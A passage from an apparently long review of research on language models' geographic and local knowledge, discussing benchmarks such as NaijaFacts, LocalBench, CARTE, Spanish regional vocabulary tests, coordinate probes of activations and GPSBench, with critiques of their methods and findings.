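Overall accuracy was 40.1%, ranging from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. These totals understate how much the model's knowledge of statistics varies between countries, because it correctly answered nearly all of the roughly 25 questions on politics and culture for each country. If it got 24 of them right for every country, its accuracy on statistics alone was about 11% for Chad and 49% for Morocco. Small differences between countries mean little, since each country's overall score has a margin of error of about 9 points.

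The extension shows that the problem is not limited to Nigeria or to one survey. But it has no matching questions about politics and culture outside Africa, so it does not show how much of the gap between statistics and other facts is specific to Africa. Numerical questions about rich countries are also hard for models. Afolabi and colleagues cite low scores on such questions in LocalBench, a test about American counties.

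### How often the training text covers a topic

A common explanation for such gaps is that models learn facts less reliably when their training text seldom mentions them. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran explain the low scores on Africa and Asia in ListQA this way, but they did not measure the training text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories appear in the open training data of OLMo 2. A few, including the United States and France, appear very often, while most appear far less.

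Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on a model's size and how much has been written about a topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated system checked whether each reference existed and whether its details were right, and a language model judged its relevance. They multiplied the two ratings to get a quality score from 0 to 1.

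For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the researchers fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the number of weights in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue, and stands in for the topic's frequency in training text. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It rises slowly at first, fastest around 0.5, and slowly again near 1. For example, the formula gives these scores:

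| Size of model | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.51 | 0.81 |

If one topic has a tenth as many works as another, a model must be about twice as large to reach the same score on it, because 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2. Larger models can therefore compensate for scarce text, but the rarest topics require far larger ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, which has only 32 works in the catalogue. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout.

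They propose that a model stores more facts than its activations have separate directions for, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and larger models have less interference. A model can retrieve a fact when its signal is strong enough to stand out from the interference. Consistent with this, larger models recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The smallest models often reused a template. For example, eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different publication years.

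The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores, with size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for 18. But it may not apply to national statistics. A model asked for ten references can choose the most famous papers, and large topics have more of them, whereas a question about Nigeria's fertility rate requires one particular figure. The study is also correlational and covers only English.

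If the same curve applied to statistics, a fall from 50% to 20% would correspond to about a thousandfold difference in frequency. Afolabi and colleagues did not count how often their gold answers appear in any training text, so nobody yet knows whether the real difference is that large.

### Equal scores for Britain and the United States

Afolabi and colleagues reject a simpler version of the frequency explanation, that models know a country's statistics better because the country is more prominent online. The United States is far more prominent than the United Kingdom, yet the models' average scores for the two countries differ by at most one point in any language. The researchers infer that online prominence cannot cause the 30-point gap with Nigeria.

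Comparing the United States with Britain, two heavily documented countries, cannot show how prominence affects what models know about countries with much less coverage, because the benefit of prominence could level off. Journalists, researchers and encyclopedias may repeat British statistics often enough for models to learn them, in which case more text about the United States would add little. Coverage of Nigeria could fall well below the level needed for this.

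In the formula from Smith and colleagues, scores rise fastest around 50%, which was the average for both countries, and level off near 100%. Even at 50%, three times as much text would add only about 5 points. When one model answers two sets of 100 questions, the difference between its scores has a margin of error of about 14 points. Averaging eight models narrows that margin, but by less if they miss many of the same questions. A real 5-point advantage for the United States could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

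Total mentions of a country are also a poor guide to how often its statistics appear. Much American text is about films, sport and politics and never mentions the birth rate. Afolabi and colleagues say Nigeria differs from the other two countries in how much knowledge the models have of it, but this restates the gap without explaining it. Adding Ireland or New Zealand to the comparison would help, since both publish detailed statistics but attract much less attention than the United States.

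### Figures in report tables

The researchers think models lack Nigeria's figures because of how they are published. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. A model may therefore learn little from figures that are freely available. If this is right, developers should give models access to official tables through retrieval instead of just training them on more text.

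The high scores on politics and culture and the better results on the statistical system fit this account, because prose often covers such facts. But the 11 questions about the statistical system are also the only Nigerian ones whose answers are not numbers. The models may do worse on numbers for other reasons, such as the need to give an exact value.

Numbers are not always hard for models, however. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, all 30 models chose the right diameter for the golden sphere at Auroville, a township in India. Although the question was multiple-choice, the result suggests that models can learn an obscure local number when encyclopedias and travel writing repeat it.

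British and American agencies also publish their statistics in tables, and the models did far better on those. Publication format therefore cannot explain the gap between countries unless other writers restate British and American figures in prose more often, which would make frequency part of the explanation. The World Bank figures in the 54-country extension also count against the format explanation, because they are available from a public database and not just in PDF reports. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing figures that appear only in tables with figures from the same survey that news articles also quote.

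### Facts that a model holds but cannot retrieve

A model's weights may contain a fact even if the model answers wrongly in every language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish facts that a model has encoded from facts it can recall. Their example is the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A model may correctly complete a passage about the band but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club.

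They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models ten questions about each, with eight attempts per question. The grade for question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

To test encoding, the researchers showed the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it either continue the text or answer a question about it. A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of these tasks. It counts as known if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, which use different wordings and ask about the fact in both directions.

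The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without extra reasoning beforehand, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. The gap between encoding and recall was wider for facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show.

| Measure | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth of pages |
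|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts known with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Across the models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but only 5–20% of those that were not encoded. This supports the idea that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

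The definitions widen the gap between encoding and knowledge, since a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact but all four to count as knowing it. The original passage, about 100 words long, may also help a model work out an answer it has not stored. But the same definitions apply to popular and rare facts, so they do not by themselves explain why recall falls so much more than encoding.

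The usual test for a knowledge failure is whether a model still answers wrongly when the place is named. These results complicate that test, because such a model may only need a different prompt or more time to reason. Asking for answers in English, which Afolabi and colleagues suggest as a test of whether facts are encoded but not retrieved, does not test this because the question gives the model no more help in finding the fact. A direct test would show the models a passage or table from the Nigerian survey, cut off just before the missing figure, and ask them to supply it.

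Recall failure probably explains only part of the NaijaFacts results. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to text other than Wikipedia, a prominent source that developers are likely to include in training. A model is much less likely to have encoded a figure from the middle of a survey table than a fact from Wikipedia. Still, the NaijaFacts prompts allowed only the answer, so the models may have missed some figures that they could have recalled by working through the question first.

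### Asking in the country's own language

If most writing about a place is in the local language, asking in that language might help a model find the facts. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* with what they describe as 10,000 country-related facts. These are about 805 questions, each in 13 languages. Every question asks which country a person, city, landmark or festival belongs to, and each language stands for one country, such as Arabic for Saudi Arabia.

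All 14 open models made fewer errors when the question was in the language of the correct country. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time in the matching language and 9.9% of the time in other languages. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B was wrong 10.0% and 45.8% of the time. For example, several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not in English.

A default locale could produce the same pattern. A model that answered "Saudi Arabia" to every question in Arabic would make no errors on Saudi facts in Arabic, even if it had learned none of them. Unfamiliar spellings also caused some errors. Llama 3 70B placed the French city of Dijon in Brazil when asked in Hindi, apparently confusing its name with Rio de Janeiro.

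*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces XNationQA, a test that avoids the problem of default countries. Its 49,280 multiple-choice questions cover 1,760 wars, leaders, monuments and national parks in nine countries, with four wordings for each item in each of seven languages. For a monument or park, the wrong options are other regions of the same country, so guessing the country from the language does not help.

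Here, models were not generally more accurate in a country's own language, and they often did better in English. Across all nine countries, GPT-4 located 97% of the national parks correctly in English but only 60% in Chinese. Averaged over all the languages, though, it was about as accurate on facts about China and India as on those about the United States, at nearly 80%. A model can therefore be accurate about a country but perform poorly in its language.

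XNationQA probably favors English somewhat, because the researchers took their lists from English Wikipedia and used software to translate the questions. Some scores are also lower because the models are weak in the language of the question. Mixtral, an open model, gave the right birth year for leaders 89% of the time in English but only 9% in Hindi, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The test covers no countries in Africa or South America.

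*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite, that models answer questions about a culture better in its own language than in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did better on questions about Chinese culture in Chinese. The amount and kind of text in each language may explain part of the disagreement. Chinese has an enormous written record of Chinese life, whereas Yorùbá has little text online and Nigeria publishes its survey reports in English. This is consistent with the NaijaFacts results, where questions about Nigeria in Yorùbá had the lowest average score.

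### Why everyday culture gives a different answer

Some studies of African languages find that language limits models more than missing knowledge does. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about pictures of everyday life in 12 African countries. Native speakers wrote each question in English and in one of 15 African languages. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the difference in conclusions to the subject matter. In their view, the web covers everyday culture well, so models have the knowledge but fail to use it when the language changes. Official statistics are largely missing from the web, so changing the language has little effect on what models can answer about them.

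The two studies also measure the problem differently. Tonja and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 13–47 points between English and the African languages on general tests of reasoning and knowledge, and by 2–19 points on cultural questions. They treat the first range as the gap in language understanding and the second as the gap in cultural knowledge. But both ranges come from changing the language, so neither measures how much cultural knowledge is missing.

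The cultural questions that models get wrong in English are a better guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.7% on the multiple-choice questions in English and 76.3% in the African languages, a drop of only 2.4 points, but it got more than 21% wrong even in English. Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B got half of the questions wrong in English and scored 18 points lower in the African languages. By the NaijaFacts method, missing knowledge would be the larger problem for both models, although some of the errors may come from misreading the pictures.

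Models also answer questions about everyday culture less accurately than Afolabi and colleagues suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in English fell to 38% when it had to supply its own answers. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* found that open models are weaker on celebrities, music and films than on history and geography, even in European languages. Only four of the 30 models correctly identified what appears on the pin worn by Katniss in *The Hunger Games*.

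## What models know about counties, regions and local words

A model that knows a country's national statistics may know very little about its counties, and one that writes fluent Spanish may not know which word for "car" people use in Argentina. Averages for a whole country or language hide such gaps, which can look larger or smaller depending on how researchers ask the questions.

### Questions about 526 American counties

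*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compiles 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 US states. Counties are the smallest American administrative areas with consistently published social and economic statistics. The paper divides local knowledge into three kinds.

| Kind | What it covers | Example from official statistics | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Living in a place and using it | Share of residents in the same home for more than five years | 4,237 |
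| Cognitive | Local history, culture and environment | Share of cropland that farmers fertilize | 7,029 |
| Relational | Social ties and civic life | Votes cast in the 2020 presidential election | 3,516 |

These labels are loose. The number of votes cast, for example, depends mainly on how many people live in the county.

Of the questions, 6,120 came from official statistics, mostly the census. Another 4,662 came from local news articles published in 2020 and 2021, and 4,000 came from local Reddit forums between January 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI's o3 wrote the news and forum questions, and a second model filtered out subjective or unclear ones.

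A typical numerical question asks for a county's median household income. An answer counts as correct only if it is within 2% of the official figure, so $58,000 is wrong for a county where the median is $60,000. One narrative question asks when a climate program began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Glacier National Park, Montana, and Gao and colleagues give the answer as 2005. They took the question from a Missoula County news report, but the glacier is in Flathead County, so a question's county label can reflect where the news came from instead of the place the question is about.

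The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and also ran two of them with web search, making 13 systems in all. An LLM judge marked the narrative answers and agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample of 200.

| Model | Narrative questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
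| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.7% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% |
| Five Qwen3 models | 22.9–28.0% | 2.2–6.6% |

The numerical scores are very low, partly because of the 2% rule, which most of the WorldBench answers about North America would also have failed. NaijaFacts, which gave no partial credit, is a somewhat closer comparison. The models Afolabi and colleagues tested got about half of the US national statistics right in English, while no model in LocalBench got more than 13% of the county figures right without search. The models and questions differ, but the drop in accuracy from a country to its own counties may be as large as the 30-point drop from the United States to Nigeria.

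The numerical results may also come from a small sample. Every published accuracy and answer rate for these questions matches a multiple of 1/226 after rounding, which suggests that Gao and colleagues scored only 226 of the roughly 3,000 questions in the full set. If so, the top two scores, 15.5% and 12.8%, represent 35 and 29 correct answers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some models also guessed more often than others. GPT-4o answered only 40% of the numerical questions and GPT-4.1 answered all of them, but each got 6.2% of all the numerical questions right, so GPT-4.1 gave many more wrong figures.

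### Web search and model size

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on narrative questions by 4.3 points but did not change its numerical score. The abstract of LocalBench puts Gemini's gain at 13.6 points, but that figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. With search, GPT-4.1's narrative score fell by 11.4 points and its numerical score rose by 9.3. LocalBench did not test Claude or Qwen with search.

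GPT-4.1 with search gave no real answer to 7% of the narrative questions. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, it would have scored about 43%, below its 47% without search, so it must also have given more wrong answers with search than without. Gao and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they filter out poor sources. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini also used different search tools, so the test can't separate the model's handling of the results from the quality of the search.

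Larger models did not consistently do better. Among the Qwen3 models, the narrative score rose from 22.9% with 8 billion weights to 27.5% with 14 billion, then stayed almost flat up to 235 billion. The largest model uses only about 22 billion of its weights for each word, so it is closer to the smaller models than its total size suggests. It also had the best numerical score in the family, at 6.6%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the design of current models is poorly suited to local knowledge. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because a model of any design will fail if its training text rarely mentions a county's figures.

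### Rural and urban counties

LocalBench has 3,793 questions about rural counties and 6,823 about urban ones, but Gao and colleagues do not compare accuracy between them. The benchmark may also leave out the least documented places, because the researchers took official statistics only from counties with complete data, which were 681 of the more than 3,000 US counties. From those 681, they sampled equal numbers of urban, suburban and rural counties.

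Two of the same researchers, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), later made the comparison in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, using more than 12,000 questions from census data, local news and social media. Models did better on urban areas than on rural ones when the questions came from news, but worse when they came from social media. The researchers attribute the social media result to the slang and more complex conversations of dense cities. Another possible reason is that a big city's forum covers narrower topics, such as a single street or bus route. Whether models appear to know more about urban or rural areas therefore depends on the source of the questions.

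### Thirteen French regions

LocalBench mostly asks models to supply an answer. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos et al., 2026) instead uses multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can tell one region from another. It has 3,132 questions in French about the 13 regions of metropolitan (European) France. Each question has one right answer, three wrong ones and "I don't know", which counts as wrong. Many of the wrong answers come from other French regions. One hard question asks which territory, annexed in 1768, kept Italian in its notarial records until the mid-19th century. The answer is Corsica, and the other options include Savoy and the County of Nice.

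Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from French public documents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of them, and Claude Opus 5 screened the rest. The volunteers then reviewed the questions that more than 90% of the models got wrong and removed 41 whose answers were disputed or unclear.

The best of the 32 open models, the French-built Luciole-23B, scored 75.6% without worked examples. Three models accessed through their developers' servers did better. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash scored about 85–87%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95%. Gemini may have had an advantage because an earlier model from the same family wrote the questions.

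The table gives the average accuracy of the 32 open models for some of the areas.

| Area | Average accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| France as a whole | 68.0% | 141 |
| Île-de-France (Paris) | 63.5% | 324 |
| Corsica | 60.2% | 107 |
| Grand Est | 59.2% | 246 |
| Occitanie | 51.9% | 212 |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 51.7% | 137 |

A test with only national questions would not have shown the lower scores on every region or the 12-point gap between the best- and least-known regions. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute the regional differences to how well the training text covers each region, but they did not measure that text. Population alone does not explain the order, since Corsica, the least populous of the 13 regions, ranked second, while Occitanie, with about 6 million people, ranked second to last. Corsica's distinctive history and language may make its questions easier to answer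 by elimination.

The mix of topics explains only part of the gap. Questions about Île-de-France are more often about institutions, the topic the models answer most accurately, while those about Centre-Val de Loire are more often about population, one of their weaker topics. If Luciole-23B had matched its average accuracy for each topic in both regions, the gap would have been about 3 points. The actual gap was 16 points, with 81.2% accuracy for Île-de-France and 65.0% for Centre-Val de Loire.

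Accuracy rose more with model size here than in LocalBench. Across the 32 models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 28 points more accuracy. The models also differ in age and training, but the Luciole family shows a similar rise, from 42.4% with 1 billion parameters to 70.1% with 8 billion and 75.6% with 23 billion. Most of the gain comes at the smaller sizes, as in the Qwen3 results. LocalBench tested no model with fewer than 8 billion parameters, so it could not show the steepest part of the rise.

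The CARTE-LV subset has 220 questions about regional words, expressions and grammar. Models built for French had no clear advantage on it. Luciole-23B scored 77.3%, slightly below the multilingual Mistral Nemo at 78.6%. Luciole-23B answered all 18 Corsican questions correctly but only 8 of 17 about Centre-Val de Loire, where everyday speech is closer to standard French and offers fewer clues. With 11 to 21 questions per region, the subset can reveal only very large differences.

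### Spanish words in 21 countries

The word for a thing also varies by country. In Spain, a car is a "coche", while "carro" is more common in many Latin American countries. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested ten models on such differences. The gold answers come from VARILEX, a database in which local linguists marked the words people mainly use in each country. It covers 934 concepts and counts Puerto Rico as a country.

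Both question formats tell the model which country it is from:

- The yes-no format asks whether the model usually uses a given word for a given thing. It has 10,164 questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them.
- The multiple-choice format lists all the words for a thing and asks the model to pick every one it would usually use. It has 16,637 questions.

Kawasaki scores the yes-no answers with F1, the combination of precision and recall that ListQA also uses. The multiple-choice score compares the set of gold words, A, with the set the model picks, B:

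J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J_adj = (J − E[J]) / (1 − E[J]), where E[J] ≈ st / (N(s + t) − st)

J is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. E[J] is roughly the overlap that random picks would produce. N is the number of words on the list, and s and t are the sizes of A and B. The adjusted score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an overlap no better than chance.

The list for "car" has six words. Spain mainly uses one of them, "coche", while Argentina uses "auto", "automóvil" and "coche". A location-blind model that always picks "coche" alone scores 1 for Spain. Its adjusted score for Argentina is about 0.22, because J is 1/3 and E[J] is 3/21. It scores 0 wherever people don't use "coche".

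Eight of the ten models scored highest on Spain in the yes-no format, and nine did in the multiple-choice format. The table shows each country's average score across the ten models and the amount of text from that country in CEREAL, a large collection of Spanish-language text. The distance from Spain is 1 − J for the words that Spain and the other country use, so a higher number means fewer words in common.

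| Country | Text in CEREAL (billions of tokens) | Distance from Spain | Yes-no score | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 48.8 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Argentina | 12.8 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Chile | 6.6 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Colombia | 4.9 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

(A token is a word or piece of a word.)

### Why the two formats point to different causes

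Equatorial Guinea came last in the yes-no format but third in the multiple-choice format. To explain such differences, Kawasaki fitted a regression for each model and format, predicting each country's score from the amount of text and the distance from Spain. Yes-no scores were generally more strongly associated with the amount of text, and multiple-choice scores with distance from Spain.

A yes-no question shows one word on its own, so the model needs to have seen that word linked to that country, which is more likely if the country has a lot of text. A multiple-choice question shows the competing words together, so a model that favors Spain's words will do well on countries that share them, such as Equatorial Guinea. These overlaps, called answer collisions, can make a default to Spain look like knowledge of Equatorial Guinea.

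However, the yes-no scores also depend on how readily a model answers "yes". Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 1.5% of the words it should have, and scored zero for 15 countries. The prompt asks about the model's own habits, so it may have answered "no" because it is not a person from Honduras or Peru. A model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67, and only two of the ten models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, beat this. On their scores, Equatorial Guinea ranked seventh and ninth of the 21 countries, despite its tiny amount of text. It therefore comes last on average because of the weaker models, several of which hardly ever answered "yes" for that country.

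Chile is also hard to explain with either cause. It has the fourth-largest amount of text, yet every model got its lowest multiple-choice score there. Kawasaki points to the distance between Chilean vocabulary and Spain's, but Colombia and Costa Rica are even further from Spain and scored much higher. Chile's average of 0.14 is about what picking the first few words on each list scores across all countries. Kawasaki acknowledges that errors in the database may contribute to the differences between countries. Unusual labels for Chile would lower every model's score.

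Each regression has only 21 data points, and Spain could strongly influence the results because it has by far the most text and a distance of zero. The two formats also use different sets of words and different scores. Asking about the same words in both formats would better test whether the format itself changes a country's rank.

VARILEX also gives each country a single set of main words. A word that people use every day in one part of Colombia but rarely in the rest of the country may count as marginal for all of Colombia, so a model can lose points for giving the right word to a user in that area.

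## Testing for maps, coordinates and distances inside a model

A model that can't give a county's household income may still be able to locate the county. Researchers test for this spatial knowledge in two ways. In behavioural probes, they ask the model for coordinates, distances, directions or ratings of places and check the replies. In representational probes, they try to read the location from the model's activations instead. Both kinds of probe show that language models learn a rough map of the world from text, but a model can learn this map without learning about local rules or services.

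### Asking for coordinates

*Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser, 2023) tested open models by having them complete sentences such as "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are" for 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. Meta's LLaMA 13B gave coordinates for 89% of the cities, with an average error of 864 km. OPT 13B, an earlier Meta model of the same size, gave them for only 18%, with an average error of 2,452 km.

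These averages leave out cities for which a model gave no coordinates, so a model can look more accurate by answering less often. When the prompt used the words "latitude and longitude" instead, LLaMA 13B's error fell to 386 km and its answer rate fell to 31%. Adding three worked examples to the original prompt raised the answer rate to 99% and the error to 1,069 km.

Bhandari and colleagues also had LLaMA 13B complete phrases such as "Albany is near" and "Albany and" for 93 American cities. The places it named after "near" were closer to the city than those it named after "and". When the prompt left out the state, the places clustered around both Albany, New York, and Albany, California. The researchers note that the model could produce the same pattern without any knowledge of distance, just from which cities often appear together in text.

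In their third test, they reconstructed maps of cities with multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that the distances between them match a given table as closely as possible. They compared a layout based on real distances with one based on distances derived from the model. The distances in such a layout must be consistent with one another. For example, if two cities are 100 km apart and a third is 1,000 km from one of them, the third cannot be 300 km from the other.

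### Reading coordinates from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama 2 models and saved the activations at the end of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activations:

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one place, and the corresponding row of Y holds its true latitude and longitude. W contains the probe's weights. The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second penalizes large weights so that the probe is less likely to fit quirks of the places it learns from. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty. For a new place with activations a, the predicted coordinates are aŴ.

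The largest model, Llama 2 70B, has 8,192 activations at each layer, so a probe has enough weights to memorize a great deal about the places used to fit it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore scored the probe on places they had held out:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y_i − ŷ_i‖² / Σ‖y_i − ȳ‖²

Here y_i is a place's true location, ŷ_i is the predicted one, and ȳ is the average location. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average location scores 0. For Llama 2 70B, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the place's name made little difference, so the activations contain this information even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

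An R² of 0.91 still leaves large errors. The typical error is about 30% of the typical distance from the average location, since √(1 − 0.91) = 0.3. *there is a globe in your llm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes repeating the experiment with Llama 3 8B. The average error was 535 miles, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin, even after excluding about 7,000 places whose country the model got wrong.

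### Holding out whole countries

A probe can score well even if the model has no map. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. The probe can learn the coordinates of the middle of France from its training examples and predict them for every French town. The map would then come from the coordinates the researchers used to train the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict the locations of those places. For each left-out place, they measured the proximity error, which is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Lower is better, and random predictions score 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places from the country.

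The probes tended to put the held-out country in the right direction from the center of the data but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned more than country labels. The model might still have learned labels for regions that cross borders, such as the Balkans, which would help a probe place a country it had never seen.

### Whether the model uses the map

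Even an excellent fit shows only that someone who knows the true coordinates can find a way to calculate them from the activations. The rest of the model may never combine the activations that way. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects more broadly in *muddles about models*. He has little doubt about the results but argues that a correlation with space is not a causal model of the world.

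To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as in activation patching. Gurnee and Tegmark did a limited test of this kind on Llama 2 7B. They found individual neurons whose weights closely matched the probe's, set one neuron at a time to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. Zeroing one neuron worsened predictions most in descriptions of climate, while zeroing another worsened them most in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe".

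The model therefore uses these neurons when it writes about places. But the published examples are only the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron, and a model can predict "Europe" from a simple label without using coordinates.

### Rating places

A model that can't give exact coordinates may still correctly rank places by temperature or population density. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate 2,000 locations from 0.0 to 9.9 on various topics. Each prompt gave the coordinates, the address and a list of nearby places. The best rank correlations with real data ranged from 0.78 for how built-up an area is to 0.89 for average temperature.

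The researchers also asked about the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of residents, for which there is no correct ranking of places. Models gave lower ratings to poorer places, and the correlation with infant survival reached 0.70. The bias score combines this correlation with two other quantities:

B = ρ(x, y) · MAD(x) · a²

Here x is the ratings, and y is the infant mortality rate, used as a measure of poverty. The rank correlation between them is ρ, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of prompts the model answers. If ρ is −0.7, MAD is 1 and the model answers every prompt, B is −0.7. If it answers only half of them, B is −0.175.

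A model can score near zero and still rank places in a biased way. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested six decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, on the same 2,000 locations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated the intelligence of residents at about 5.0 almost everywhere, so its score was close to zero. The small differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. All six models rated poorer places lower on all five subjective topics.

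Wongso and colleagues also varied how the prompt identified the location. The table gives the rank correlations with real data.

| Topic | Coordinates only, five models | Coordinates only, GPT-6 Luna | Place name only, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.82–0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Infant mortality | 0.69–0.84 | 0.71 | 0.59–0.93 |
| Rainfall and other precipitation | 0.70–0.75 | 0.70 | 0.87–0.94 |
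| Lights at night | 0.23–0.32 | 0.70 | 0.79–0.87 |
| Population density | 0.34–0.40 | 0.70 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Built-up area | 0.24–0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69–0.77 |

Temperature changes gradually across a region, so a rough idea of the location is enough to estimate it. Population density can change within a few kilometers, and most of the models needed the place's name to estimate it well, probably because people write about places by name, so a name is more closely associated than coordinates with what the model has read.

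### From the right country to the right city

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on a much wider range of skills. Its 57,800 items cover 17 tasks. Nine tasks require only calculation, such as finding the distance between two points from their coordinates, and eight require knowledge of real places.

In one task, models had to name the city at a given pair of coordinates. Depending on the model, 59–97% of answers were in the right country, 26–73% were in the right state or province, and 1–23% named the right city. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city most often. Wrong answers were often better-known cities in the same country or region.

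The city scoring is somewhat harsh because GPSBench represents each city by a single point. The right answer for 41.12° north, 8.65° west is Canidelo, in Portugal, so a model that answered "Porto", whose center is about 5 km away, would get no credit. The models also had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

Average accuracy on this task was 14.7% in North America but 2.6% in South Asia. Accuracy on calculation tasks such as distance varied by less than 9 points between regions. The regional gap therefore comes mainly from knowledge of places rather than difficulty with coordinates. *UrbanGeoEval* (Bao, Qi and colleagues) separates these abilities at the scale of a city. One part of the test requires knowledge of facts about the city, while the other supplies the facts and tests only reasoning.

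Truong and colleagues argue that models understand coordinates instead of recalling memorized pairs of coordinates and places. Accuracy hardly changed when they shifted the coordinates at random by up to about 1 km. But 1 km is only about 0.01 degrees of latitude, so a model that had memorized coordinates to one decimal place would usually still find a match. In a more convincing test, they gave the models a city's name and one of its two coordinates. The models supplied the other to within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time on average, so they had evidently not memorized a database of cities.

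Extra training on GPSBench improved Qwen3-30B's calculations with coordinates by 4.3 points on average but lowered its score on the knowledge tasks by 1.6 points. Its accuracy at tasks such as grouping cities by continent fell by 25 points.

### Directions, distances and borders

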